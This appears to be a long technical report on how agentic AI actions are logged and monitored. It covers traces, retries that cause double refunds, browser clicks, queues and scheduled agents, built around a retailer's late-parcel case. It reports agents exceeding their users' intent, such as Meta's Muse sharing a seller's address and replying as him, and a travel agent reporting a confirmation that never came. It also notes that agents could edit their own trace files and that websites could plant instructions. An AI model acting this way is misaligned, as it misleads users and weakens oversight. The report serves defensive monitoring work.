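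The framework can change a request after the model has made it. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a mediator between the model's decision and the external action that can allow, block or rewrite the action. Suppose the model requests a refund of £499 and the retailer's mediator reduces it to the permitted maximum of £50. If the tool returns only "Refund accepted", the provider's log shows a refund of £499, although the retailer refunded only £50. Paduraru and colleagues would attach the mediator's verdicts to the trace of each run, which would expose the change, but they have not yet reported how well their framework works in practice.

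A framework may also pass work between model providers. The retailer could run its refund agent on one company's model and its delivery agent on another's. The first provider then receives the refund conversation, and the second receives the courier booking and any summary the framework included. Neither provider can check the other's half, so only the framework can monitor the whole run.

When a deployer runs a model on its own hardware, there is no provider log. Wang and colleagues report that a growing number of online agent systems use openly available models this way, partly because of concerns about data security. They give no count, so it is unclear how many systems lack a provider log. The missing log matters most when misuse is deliberate. If GTG-1002, the group that misused Claude Code, had run its own model, no outside company would have had its requests to examine.

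For an honest deployer, a local model can be easier to monitor than a rented one. The deployer can log every input and output, as well as data from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. Wang and colleagues suggest that such data could help detect errors that start within the model. But only the deployer then holds the record, so an outside auditor has to trust that it is complete.

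### Framework traces

Much of the missing information passes through the framework, so that is the natural place to record it. Frameworks usually store it as a trace, a set of time-stamped records that belong to one task and share an identifier. Each record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the normal server-side setup of the Agents SDK traces model calls, tool calls, hand-offs and guardrails (checks on an agent's inputs and outputs). The traces go to a dashboard on OpenAI's platform by default, so OpenAI may hold a record of hand-offs that its API traffic alone would not reveal. Developers can send the traces elsewhere instead, or omit inputs and outputs to protect private data.

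A trace contains only the events that someone arranged to record. If the retailer's refund tool pays the customer, closes the complaint and alerts the warehouse, the trace may hold one span with the tool's name, arguments and return value. The developer can add a span for each operation but has to know which ones matter. Setup errors also leave gaps. *OpenAI Agents Traces*, a guide to one company's tracing product, tells developers to connect two separate recording modules so that the trace captures the model calls made during an agent's run. The product finds both modules automatically in Python, but the developer has to name them in TypeScript. A missing module is hard to notice because the trace could still look normal.

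The span for a shell command can leave out much of what the command does. When a coding agent runs `npm install`, for example, the package manager may download hundreds of packages and run their installation scripts. The framework's span contains the command's text, printed output and exit code, but only a monitor in the operating system can record the individual processes and connections. An agent with broad shell access might also be able to edit trace files stored on the same machine, so a deployer who wants reliable evidence should send the traces elsewhere as they are written.

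Even a complete trace may not reveal that an action was wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that reads receipts, classifies expenses, checks the policy and submits claims for reimbursement. It classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it. Every span is marked successful, and the sequence of steps is normal. Someone can catch the mistake only by comparing the receipt with the classification, so the trace must have kept both. The survey compares 17 monitoring tools and concludes that the data available from agent systems is often unreliable, incomplete or lacking in meaning. This conclusion is a judgement from the literature, as the survey didn't measure how much each tool misses.

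### A refund issued twice

These gaps combine in the late parcel example. Suppose the retailer built its system with LangGraph, gave the refund step a 30-second time limit and the default retry policy, and uses a second provider's model for its delivery agent. On the day of the complaint, the payment company is slow to reply.

| Time | Event | Provider's log | Framework's saved state | Payment company's ledger |
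|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The model requests a £4.99 refund | The function call | The function call | Nothing |
| 14:02:11 | The refund step starts and sends the request | No change | No change | Nothing |
| 14:02:15 | The payment company pays, but its reply is delayed | No change | No change | One refund |
| 14:02:41 | The step reaches its time limit, and the framework discards the attempt | No change | No change | One refund |
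| 14:02:42 | A second attempt starts, and the company pays again and replies | No change | No change | Two refunds |
| 14:02:43 | The framework saves the result and calls the model | "Refund accepted" | One refund | Two refunds |
| 14:02:46 | The framework hands the case to the delivery agent | A new conversation, at the second provider | The hand-over and a summary | Two refunds |

The model made one request and received one result, so both the provider's log and the saved state are consistent with a single refund. The payment company had no obvious reason to reject the second refund, because two refunds of £4.99 come to much less than the £62 the customer had paid for the order.

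The hand-over then passes the error to the delivery agent, in a summary that lists a £4.99 refund to the customer. The agent has no reason to check the ledger before booking the courier. The apology email will mention £4.99 too. Three records now show the same wrong amount, but they all derive from the same saved result, so their agreement is not evidence that the amount is correct.

A trace that lists each attempt would show a timeout followed by a success. LangGraph makes the attempt number available to the code inside a step, so the developer can record it. The timeout doesn't show whether the first attempt made the payment, so LangChain advises developers to check with the outside service before they try to correct anything.

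The retailer could have prevented the second refund with an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment company recognise two requests as the same operation. The key has to stay the same when the step is retried, so LangChain's solution is to derive it from something saved before the step begins, such as the order number and the type of refund. If the refund step instead generates a random key and then times out, the framework discards the key with the rest of the attempt. The retry then generates a new key, and the payment company pays twice. The payment company also has to support idempotency keys, which the developer should check in its documentation.

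A developer can instead forbid the retry. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a toolkit for long-running workflows that runs each step at least once by default. Its documentation recommends running a step at most once for card charges and one-off text messages. With this setting, a customer might not get a refund if the connection fails at the wrong moment, and an employee would have to find and check the case.

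Correcting an account after a mistaken payment doesn't erase the payment. Wang and colleagues compared repairing an agent's run after it ended with interrupting it partway through. The agent attempted 32 tasks, including order processing, three times each. They inserted an error into 72 of the 96 runs, and every change to an order left a permanent entry in an audit record. When the system tried to repair a run only after it had ended, the final state was correct in 99% of runs, but the share of runs without an unsafe operation stayed at 50%. That share rose to 87.5% when a monitor watched the steps and interrupted the agent.

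The monitor found all 72 faulty runs and raised no false alarms. A deployer should expect worse results, because the researchers chose the errors and had access to the agent's messages, tool calls and saved states. The remaining failures were harmful actions that became irreversible before the monitor's next check. The retailer's second refund would be the same kind of failure if its monitor checked the case only after the step had finished.

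## Browser automation and screen control

In the late-parcel case, the delivery agent has to book the new delivery on the courier's website, so its model outputs clicks and typed text instead of a call named `book_delivery`.

Software can operate the browser through page commands or screen control, and a harness can offer both. With page commands, the model selects an item on the page, such as a button. With screen control, the model receives a screenshot and returns a position on it.

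### Page commands

A browser turns each web page into a tree of elements, such as headings, text boxes and buttons, called the document object model (DOM). A browser driver is a program that reads this tree and operates the browser for other software. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) states that most web agents rely on drivers such as Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer.

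The harness first uses the driver to describe the page to the model in text. For the courier's booking page, the description might be:

```
heading "Rebook a delivery"
textbox "Parcel number" [e12]
combobox "Delivery day" [e15]
button "Confirm booking" [e21]
```

The booking then goes through as follows.

1. The model returns a function call with a tool name such as `click` and the reference `e21`.
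2. The driver finds the element that has this reference.
3. The driver typically checks that the button is visible and working, scrolls to it and clicks it.
4. The browser runs whatever code the courier attached to the button.
5. The driver reads the changed page, and the harness sends the model a new description.

A reader needs the preceding page description to interpret the log entry `click e21`, because the harness may give `e21` to a different element on the next page. The description makes the entry fairly readable, but the courier chooses the button labels, and one labelled "Continue" can complete a booking. The description may also omit parts of the page. If the harness leaves out tick boxes to save space, neither the model's input nor the log will show that the courier had already ticked "Leave with a neighbour".

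### Screen control

Under screen control, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model might return this:

```json
{ "action": "left_click", "coordinate": [412, 630] }
```

The model gives the position of a click as distances in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. If the harness shrank the screenshot before sending it, it converts these distances back to a position on the real screen. It then moves the pointer there and clicks. The browser finds the topmost element at that point and runs the code attached to it. To fill in a box, the model clicks on it and outputs the text to type, and the keystrokes go to whichever box is active at that moment. The harness waits briefly, takes another screenshot and sends it to the model.

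Screen control works with any program a person could use, including those with no DOM. It is worse for monitoring because the log entry doesn't identify a button, so someone has to find the right screenshot and look up the position.

Even matching a click's coordinates to the saved screenshot can give the wrong answer. Suppose a banner loads at the top of the courier's page just after the screenshot and pushes everything else down. The model's click at (412, 630) now lands on a different button, perhaps "Return to sender". The saved screenshot has "Confirm booking" at (412, 630), so someone checking it would conclude that the agent confirmed the booking. An agent may also make a booking without clicking the button, because pressing Enter submits many web forms, and the log entry for the whole transaction would then be a single keystroke.

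### What a click sets off

The website's code determines what a click does. The courier might have written something like this for its button:

```javascript
confirmButton.onclick = async () => {
  await post("/bookings", { parcel, day, neighbour: true });
  await post("/preferences", { defaultDay: day });
  showMessage("Booked");
};
```

One click now books the delivery, lets the driver leave the parcel with a neighbour, and sets Wednesday as the default day for the retailer's later parcels. The model clicked only to book the delivery. The browser attaches the retailer's session cookie, data that identifies a logged-in user, to both requests, so the courier's server treats the new default day as the retailer's choice.

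A page can also send requests without a click. Many forms save a draft while the user types, and some look up an address as soon as the parcel number is complete. Most clicks change nothing outside the browser. For example, choosing Wednesday from a menu only alters the page. The number of clicks in a log is therefore a poor guide to the number of external effects, and a monitor can't separate safe actions from risky ones by type because nearly all of them are clicks.

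The page's address can also mislead a reader. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, part of the documentation for the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, explains that one page may combine content from several origins (roughly, separate websites). The courier's page could contain a payment company's card form. A click inside that form would go to the payment company, but a log that records only the page's address would list the courier.

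### The courier booking in three records

If the delivery agent uses screen control, the browser's network record lists the requests the browser sent and the replies it received. The browser does its own encryption, so a recorder inside it can store the contents of those requests and replies in readable form, which the retailer's network monitor could not do.

| Step | Provider's log | Browser's network record | Courier's server log |
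|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:05: the agent opens the booking page | A request to open the address, then a screenshot | The page, and dozens of requests for images, scripts and visitor statistics | A page view by the retailer's account |
| 14:03:20: it types the parcel number | The typed text | An address lookup that the page sent by itself, and the customer's address in the reply | The lookup |
| 14:03:31: it chooses Wednesday | A click at (388, 512), then a screenshot | Nothing | Nothing |
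| 14:03:40: it clicks "Confirm booking" | A click at (412, 630) | The booking request with the neighbour option, the change of default day, and a reply with the reference RB-7731 | Booking RB-7731 and the new default day |
| 14:03:42: the page displays "Booked" | A screenshot of the message | Nothing new | A text message that the courier's system sends to the customer |

The provider's log is the only one of the three that connects the booking to a model. It may also contain the reason for the booking, because the conversation includes the refund agent's summary. But it doesn't show the neighbour option or the new default day. If the customer later complains that a neighbour has her parcel, the retailer would need the network record to find out that the page, not the agent, set the option.

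The network record also has gaps. It doesn't contain the text message, which the courier's system sent from another machine. Some websites pass many messages through one open connection, so a recorder that stores only ordinary requests and replies could miss the booking. The important request is also harder to find because it is one among dozens.

The courier's log records an account, a network address and a browser version, but if one of the retailer's employees booked by hand with the same login, the entry could be almost identical.

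### Recovering the meaning of a click

The easiest improvement is to log the label of the element under the pointer. When the harness has access to the browser as well as the screen, it can query the browser for the element at (412, 630) at the moment of the click. The label adds one line of text to the log and would expose the "Return to sender" mistake. This isn't possible when the harness has only a picture of a remote screen.

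Saving a page's text and form values before and after a click shows what the agent entered and how the site responded. For a parcel booking, the first copy would contain the parcel number, the chosen day and the ticked box, and the second would contain the word "Booked". Screenshots are less precise, but they preserve what the model had to work with, which helps explain why it chose a particular button. A network capture contains the booking request itself. Browsers can also record which script sent each request, so an investigator can separate the booking from background traffic.

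None of these records rules out a later change by the courier. To rule one out, the retailer needs a confirmation from the courier's own records, which it should fetch separately. After the agent finishes, the harness can open the retailer's list of bookings and look for RB-7731. This kind of check would have caught the travel-booking agent that clicked Pay and then reported a confirmation that never appeared.

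Keeping every screenshot takes a lot of storage. A task with 40 actions needs 41 screenshots, since the one taken after each action also serves as the one before the next. At half a megabyte each, that is about 20 megabytes. A retailer with a thousand such tasks a day would collect roughly 7.5 terabytes a year, not counting network captures.

Privacy is probably the bigger obstacle. A raw network capture includes session cookies, and anyone who obtained the file could use them to act as the retailer on the courier's website until the session ended. Software can delete cookies and passwords before it stores the file. Screenshots are harder to clean, because a list of bookings shows the names and addresses of customers who have nothing to do with the case. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, raised a similar concern about personal agents in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a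 keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. An agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to it.

One compromise is to keep the full record for a few days, then delete everything except the parts around requests that changed something. Software can do most of the sorting because, by convention, web pages use GET requests to read data and other types, mainly POST, to change it. The software will miss changes on websites that ignore this convention.

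### Whether a website can recognise an agent

A website receives the browser's requests and whatever the site's scripts measure on the page, such as pointer movements and typing speed. An agent that drives an ordinary browser sends ordinary requests. The website may still detect the agent from a network address in a data centre, or from text that appears in a box all at once. These clues are unreliable, because people also connect through data centres and let password managers fill in forms. According to Marro and colleagues, many website operators can't distinguish useful agents from harmful traffic, so they block anything that looks automated or make visitors solve puzzles.

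In the best-known recent case, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can browse and shop for its user. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched, Amazon began showing Muse users a page that refused access to "an unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself when it browses. Meta had written in its account of the design that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", and Muse uses a real browser based on Chromium. Amazon still distinguished Muse sessions from those of other customers, but it hasn't explained how, so other websites can't assume they could do the same.

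Websites have an older way to turn away automated visitors, a file called robots.txt. It states which pages each program may fetch, identifying the program by the name it sends with its requests. Compliance is voluntary. Meta's documentation gives no such name for Muse, so Amazon had nothing to list and relied on its conditions of use instead. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that these conditions require agents to include identifying text in their requests.

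The law has not settled whether an agent's visit to a website counts as the user's or the software company's. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, threw out an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops on a customer's behalf. The court held that the shopper was visiting Amazon, partly because Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. It left open what would follow if the software company controlled the agent. Search Engine Journal suggests that this open question may apply to Muse, because Muse runs on cloud computers that Meta provides.

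### Signed identification

An agent can leave out text that identifies it, and any other program can copy that text. A digital signature prevents the copying. Web Bot Auth is a proposal to apply such signatures to automated web traffic. It is being developed through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes on its own website.
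2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request, such as the name of the receiving website and an expiry time.
3. The request carries the signature and information about where to find the public key.
4. The receiving website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature on a request is good evidence that software with the operator's key sent it. The courier could use the signature to record which company's agent made booking RB-7731. The signature wouldn't identify the model output behind the click or show that the retailer wanted the booking. If it covers only the website's name and the time, it also wouldn't protect the form's contents.

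A signature can confirm that a visitor is a particular agent, but a missing signature doesn't prove that the visitor is a person. The scheme therefore depends on operators choosing to identify their agents, and some currently have a good reason not to, because a signed agent is easier to refuse. Amazon's robots.txt file names 99 agents and crawlers, by Search Engine Journal's count, and refuses all of them access to the entire site.

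### Permission manifests

Marro and colleagues want to give agents a better reason to cooperate. They propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, in which a website lists what agents may do on its pages. The website can then concentrate on blocking agents that break the rules. Each rule about page elements combines a verb, a selector that picks out the elements, and a permission, with optional conditions. The courier could publish this one:

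```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#confirm-booking",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

A rule file can allow an agent to click a particular button up to ten times an hour, with a person's confirmation. The browser driver checks this file before it sends a command to the page, and blocks any command the rules forbid. The model can't override this check with anything it writes, so the check restricts the agent much more firmly than an instruction in a prompt.

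The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to users. No driver can check these mechanically, so the harness passes them to the model as text. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile website could plant instructions in the guidelines, and they advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input. Finally, the file can point to an API. If the courier later built one, an agent could find it through the file and make the booking with a named function call, which would solve much of the logging problem.

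The proposal deliberately includes no means of enforcement, so a harness that never reads the file can click anything. The courier could count the clicks from one account and notice an eleventh within the hour, but only the deployer's records could show whether a person confirmed any of them.

The rules also fit page commands much better than screen control. A driver that receives `click e21` can compare that element with the selector directly. A harness that receives the coordinates (412, 630) must first query the browser to find out which element is there, and one that controls the whole desktop may have no driver in the path. A rule about clicking the button would not cover pressing Enter unless the website added another rule for submitting the form. Even a perfect check covers only which element is clicked, so the permitted click would still change the default day.

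Marro and colleagues built a Python library for agents and a tool that generates the file for websites. These show that the idea is workable, but not that websites will adopt it. The researchers expect shops and booking sites to be interested, because such sites earn more from services than from attention. That describes a courier well, but Amazon less well, because it also earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025 and depends on people looking at its pages.

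### Gates and logs in current products

Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from a separate agent called Sentinel, which is an unusually strict control. According to Meta, each user's agent has its own virtual machine, a computer that runs as software in the cloud, and Sentinel runs on the same machine. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user.

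Muse works with stand-ins for the user's passwords. According to Meta's engineering account, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, Sentinel swaps in the real ones "at the network boundary". By then the page's scripts have turned the click into a request, so a gate there could in principle examine the courier's booking, including the neighbour option, instead of a pair of coordinates. It would still need a way to determine what a request to `/preferences` means on an unfamiliar website. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's claims about credentials.

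Meta also promises users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. A user could catch a mistake from an entry like "booked a redelivery for Wednesday" but not from "clicked a button on the courier's website", though either could appear in a complete trail. Purchases leave an additional record because the payment service Link issues a new card number for each one, according to SiliconANGLE, so a charge on that number should belong to a single purchase.

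Meta plans a version of Muse later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. This would protect users from Meta, but Meta would be unable to examine the machine's records after a mishap unless the user shared them.

Other makers restrict which websites the agent can visit. ClawdDesk's *Browser Automation*, the documentation of a small agent product, describes an agent that drives a browser through Playwright and can visit only domains its user has allowed, never the user's own machine or local network. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* describes a similar restriction for AgentCore Browser, AWS's hosted browser for agents, using a firewall that filters and logs outgoing traffic by domain. These restrictions protect against a malicious page that tries to send the agent to another domain. They do little for the courier booking,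 because a booking and a cancellation go to the same domain. An agent can also go wrong within a single site. According to Mint, for example, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government service.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells a browser that pauses an agent before a sensitive transaction and makes a person verify their identity, according to the company's *Prisma Browser Use Case*. The company also claims the most detailed audit trail in the industry, but this is a sales claim.

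### An offer accepted under "Always allow"

Muse's gate did not prevent a well-documented mishap within weeks of the launch. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto consumer technology reviewer, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. One was for a keyboard, priced at 15 Canadian dollars according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup that evening.

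The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb didn't know about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech report, says Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before telling Robb what had happened.

Robb first said that he had never approved the deal. His screenshots couldn't settle the matter, and Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* observed that a log or an explanation from Meta would be needed. Robb then went through the records with Meta, and they showed that he had chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked for permission to message buyers. The messages followed a template containing the pickup address he had entered himself. He had expected Muse to ask again before accepting an offer.

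The Los Angeles Times story confirms that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" permission. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. By this account, the permission check worked as Meta designed it, but it treated every message to a buyer as the same kind of action, although "Is it still available? Yes" and "I accept, here is my address" have very different consequences. Like a log of clicks, a permission to send messages doesn't distinguish messages by what they commit the user to, and better approval rules would have to.

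Meta was in a better position to investigate than most companies would be, because it supplied the model and the agent's computer and ran the marketplace where the deal took place. A retailer with a similar complaint about its courier booking would have to ask the courier for the courier's own records.

For another of Robb's items, Muse suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was an error. Muse had permission to send the message whatever price it gave, so a reviewer can find this kind of mistake only by comparing the message with the seller's instruction.

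The buyer couldn't tell which messages came from Robb and which from software, so he had no reason to doubt that someone was at home. Robb has proposed that Meta label the automated messages "Sent By Muse".

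## Queued messages and other delayed actions

In the late-parcel case, the agent queues its apology on Tuesday afternoon, and a separate mail program sends it on Wednesday morning.

In a message queue, a producer writes a message, a broker stores it, and a consumer collects it later and acts on it. This lets the producer carry on when the consumer is busy or offline. Here, the retailer's harness is the producer and the mail program is the consumer. RabbitMQ is a widely used broker that companies can run themselves, while Amazon SQS is one that AWS runs for its customers.

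### From the agent to the customer's inbox

Suppose the mail program starts at eight every morning. The apology then travels as follows.

1. On Tuesday at 14:03, the model returns a function call named `send_email` with the text of the apology.
2. The harness writes a message to the broker.
3. The broker stores the message and confirms it.
4. The harness returns "accepted" to the model, and the agent's run ends.
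5. On Wednesday at 08:00, the mail program asks the broker for work and receives the message.
6. The mail program looks up the customer's address, puts the text into the retailer's template and passes the email to a mail server.
7. The mail program acknowledges the message, and the broker deletes it.

The message could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "key": "apology-48213-late-parcel",
  "order_id": "48213",
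  "template": "late_parcel_apology",
  "text": "We have refunded your £4.99 delivery charge.
           Your parcel will arrive on Wednesday."
}
```

The provider's log covers steps 1 and 4. The mail program signs in to the mail server with its own account, so the server's log records the mail program, not the agent. The message doesn't mention an agent either, so by Wednesday the mail program can't distinguish this apology from one that an employee queued by hand.

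### What "accepted" means

The reply in step 4 depends on how the developer wrote the harness. *RabbitMQ vs Kafka Part 4* (Vanlightly, 2017) explains that a producer can send messages without waiting for confirmation. This avoids duplicates but can easily lose messages, so a harness that works this way might return "accepted" for an apology that never reached the broker. If the producer asks for confirmations, RabbitMQ becomes responsible for the message once it confirms receipt.

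Even a real confirmation covers only the step from the producer to the broker. According to RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, RabbitMQ confirms a message that has to survive a restart after writing it to disk, but the confirmation contains no information about consumers. RabbitMQ also confirms messages that it can't route to any queue. If a developer renames the email queue and forgets to update the harness, RabbitMQ could discard every apology and still confirm it. To prevent this, the producer can mark messages as mandatory, so that RabbitMQ returns any that it can't route before confirming them. A monitor should record these returns, because they may be the only sign that the apologies never reached a queue.

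Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and agents that work with it, advises in its integration guide for agents that an agent can claim a system accepted its message, but not that the work got done. The guide tells developers never to describe a tool that queues messages as one that "sends and confirms delivery of" anything. In its example, an agent queues a contract-renewal notice and then marks the customer's contract "Notification Dispatched". The agent has no basis for writing "Customer notified", because it doesn't know whether the notice reached the customer.

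### Retries, duplicates and failed messages

The broker can't detect whether the mail program sent the email, so it relies on the acknowledgement in step 7. Amazon SQS hides a message from other consumers while one of them works on it, and makes it available again if that consumer doesn't delete it before the visibility timeout ends. The timeout is 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*.

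If the mail server is slow on Wednesday and needs 45 seconds to accept the apology, the message reappears in the queue after 30 seconds. A second copy of the mail program then collects it, and the customer receives two apologies even though neither copy has malfunctioned. The retailer could set a longer limit, or have the mail program extend the limit while it is still working, but a longer limit also delays the retry after a real crash.

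This arrangement provides at-least-once delivery, which reduces the risk of losing a message but may deliver it twice. Duplicates can also originate in the broker. SQS stores copies of each message on several servers, and AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* explains that a copy survives if its server is unavailable when the consumer deletes the message. The consumer may then receive the message again.

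AWS also offers FIFO (first in, first out) queues, which deliver messages in order. A monitor should not assume that each message in them is acted on only once, even though AWS's *Amazon SQS FAQs* describes these queues as providing "exactly-once processing". A FIFO message also becomes available again if the consumer fails to delete it in time, so a mail program that sends the apology and then crashes before deleting the message will probably send it again. The queue can keep duplicates out of its own storage, but it can't stop the mail server from sending a second email.

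A message broker can also count a message as delivered when it never arrived. In its automatic mode, RabbitMQ counts a message as delivered as soon as it sends it, and the message is lost if the connection breaks at that moment. AWS's *Avoiding inconsistent message processing in Amazon SQS* warns that SQS can also record a delivery when the consumer never received the message. A broker's delivery count is therefore evidence of attempts, and the number of emails that customers received could be higher or lower.

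Developers deal with duplicates by making the consumer idempotent, usually with an idempotency key like the one in the apology message. The mail program keeps a table of the keys it has handled and skips any message whose key is already there. The order of its steps matters:

- If it sends the email and then saves the key, a crash in between leads to a second email, because the returning message has an unknown key.
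- If it saves the key and then sends the email, a crash in between means that the customer gets nothing, because the mail program will discard the returning message as a duplicate.

Only the receiving system can close this gap, by checking the key itself. A payment company may check it, but a mail server usually won't. A saved key therefore doesn't prove that an email was sent, so the monitor also needs the mail server's reply.

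The key must stay the same when a message is retried, as in the refund example, but it must also differ between messages. For messages sent to its hosted agents, OpenAI tells developers to use a new key for each separate message, even if the text is identical. A key that is too broad can block a legitimate action. In one of Salesforce's examples, the refund tool identifies repeats by order number and returns the first refund's transaction number for a second call. That would have prevented the double refund of £4.99. But if the same customer were owed money on Friday for a damaged item in the same order, the tool could report success and return Tuesday's transaction number without paying her. A monitor can catch this by flagging any transaction number that appears twice.

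Some messages fail every time, for example because the customer's address is invalid. If the consumer keeps returning such a message to the queue, it can circulate indefinitely. Brokers can instead move it to a dead-letter queue, a separate store for failed messages. RabbitMQ discards messages that the consumer permanently rejects unless the deployer has set up a dead-letter queue. This queue is unusually valuable for monitoring because it lists actions that the agent requested but that never took effect. Those actions can still take effect late. If an employee clears the backlog two weeks later by resending everything, the customer would get an outdated message promising a parcel "on Wednesday".

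### The provider's log after "accepted"

Of the four channels, the queue leaves the least evidence in the provider's traffic. When an agent queues an action, the harness has no outcome to return because the action hasn't happened yet. The provider may not even be able to tell from the log that there is a queue, since the tool is named `send_email` and a careless developer could have it return "Email sent" when the email has only been queued.

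The email that goes out on Wednesday can differ from the one in the provider's log. The mail program adds the retailer's template, which somebody may have edited on Tuesday evening, and uses whatever address is in the customer database at eight. If the courier reschedules the delivery overnight to Thursday, the text the model wrote correctly will be wrong by the time the customer reads it. If the message ends up in the dead-letter queue, no email goes out. The log would be identical in all these cases.

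The log may also be gone by the time the apology goes out, about 18 hours after the model wrote it. OpenAI's background mode generates a response while the application does other work. When a project with zero data retention uses this mode, OpenAI stores the response data for roughly ten minutes.

Salesforce recommends a separate feedback loop for important outcomes, such as an event that the consumer publishes when it finishes or a scheduled check on the job. If an agent later runs that check, the outcome reaches a provider's log, but in a new conversation that somebody has to match to the original one.

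### Outgoing mail and webhooks

Many delayed actions pass through systems that aren't called queues. Outgoing mail is stored at least once more, because the mail server accepts the apology, forwards it to the customer's mail service and tries again if that service is down. The mail server's acceptance is better evidence of delivery than the broker's, but a rejection can still arrive hours later. It goes to the retailer's mail account, where the agent will probably never read it.

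A webhook is a web request that one service sends to another when something happens. OpenAI, for example, can notify a deployer's server that a background response is ready. If the server doesn't confirm receipt within a few seconds, OpenAI retries for up to 72 hours, with growing pauses between attempts. Suppose the retailer classifies complaints in background mode and issues refunds when the notifications arrive. If its server is down from 18:00 on Friday until 08:00 on Monday, the 62-hour outage is shorter than the retry period, so Friday evening's responses can still lead to refunds on Monday.

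OpenAI advises that the receiving server confirm each notification immediately and pass any longer work to a background worker. The confirmation therefore shows only that the server received the notification. The same notification can occasionally arrive twice, so OpenAI includes an identifier that the receiver can use as an idempotency key. A retailer that ignores this identifier may issue two refunds for one complaint after a single answer from the model.

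### Agents that run on a schedule

A scheduled job is a stored instruction to do something later. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites and applications, lets developers build agents that schedule their own tasks. An agent can schedule a task to run in 60 seconds, on a particular date or every morning at eight. Cloudflare stores the task in a database table and wakes the agent when the task is due. If the task is ordinary code, the model provider receives no new request when it runs.

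OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, also keeps the schedule outside the model. Its *How automations work* states that automations run in its gateway process, "not inside the model", and that a database preserves them when the gateway restarts. Closing the conversation that created an automation therefore doesn't remove it.

Model providers now offer scheduled agent runs too. With Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, a deployer writes a prompt and sets a schedule, and Anthropic starts a new agent session at each scheduled time. OpenAI's *Automations* describes a similar feature for Codex that collects each run's findings in an inbox, and Microsoft offers recurring runs for agents on its Foundry platform.

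The provider can see much more with these products than with a queue, because every run involves a new conversation with the model. If the provider also hosts the agent, its record includes the steps in between. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* says these steps include turns, tool calls and subagents. The record still doesn't cover an email that the scheduled agent puts in a queue.

A monitor should collect the scheduler's records separately from the conversations, because a run that fails to start doesn't appear in the model's traffic. Anthropic records each attempt to start a run, so a failed start leaves an entry with an error and no session. However, if a deployer archives or deletes the agent, Anthropic closes the schedule without recording a failed run. The monitor should also allow for late starts, because Anthropic shifts start times to spread out its load. A weekly job due at 20:00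 may start as late as 20:09.

A run can finish without achieving anything. For scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic explains that "Succeeded" means the session ended without a reported failure. Blocked network requests and unfinished work appear only in the transcript. OpenClaw's history is more useful because it records separately whether the automation ran, whether its result reached its destination and whether it completed the whole request.

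Claude Code's scheduled tasks also make it harder to tell who acted. They run on Anthropic's servers even when the user's laptop is closed, and their code changes and Slack messages appear under the user's own name. An employee could appear to have posted a message at three in the morning when a scheduled task sent it. By default, a new task can read from and write to all the user's connected services, so the user should remove any that the task doesn't need.

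An event can also start an agent. Salesforce describes agents that begin work, with no person involved, when a payment fails or a customer abandons a shopping cart. One agent's delayed action can then start another agent's run. For example, an agent might request a refund and tell the customer that the money is on its way. If the payment company rejects the refund an hour later, the rejection might start a second agent that writes to the same customer. Counting events doesn't give the number of runs, because some events are dropped. Claude Code drops events from GitHub, a code hosting site, once a task or account exceeds its hourly limit.

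### Messages between agents

When one agent sends work to another, the consumer is also a model with tools. Salesforce's guide covers delegation through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard that lets agents on different companies' platforms pass tasks to each other. The calling agent sends a task, follows its progress and collects the result.

An ordinary program that reads messages from a queue follows fixed code, so an investigator who has the message and the right version of the code can usually work out what the program did. A model can interpret the same message in different ways. If the retailer's agent sends "Rebook parcel 48213 as soon as possible", the receiving agent chooses the day and may decide to pay for express delivery. The sender's log contains neither choice, so the monitor also needs the receiving agent's record, which another company may hold.

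On some platforms, a message can reach an agent while it is working. In OpenAI's hosted sessions, a message starts a new turn if the agent is idle and redirects the current turn if it is working. Anyone reviewing the session needs to know when the message arrived to understand why the agent changed course.

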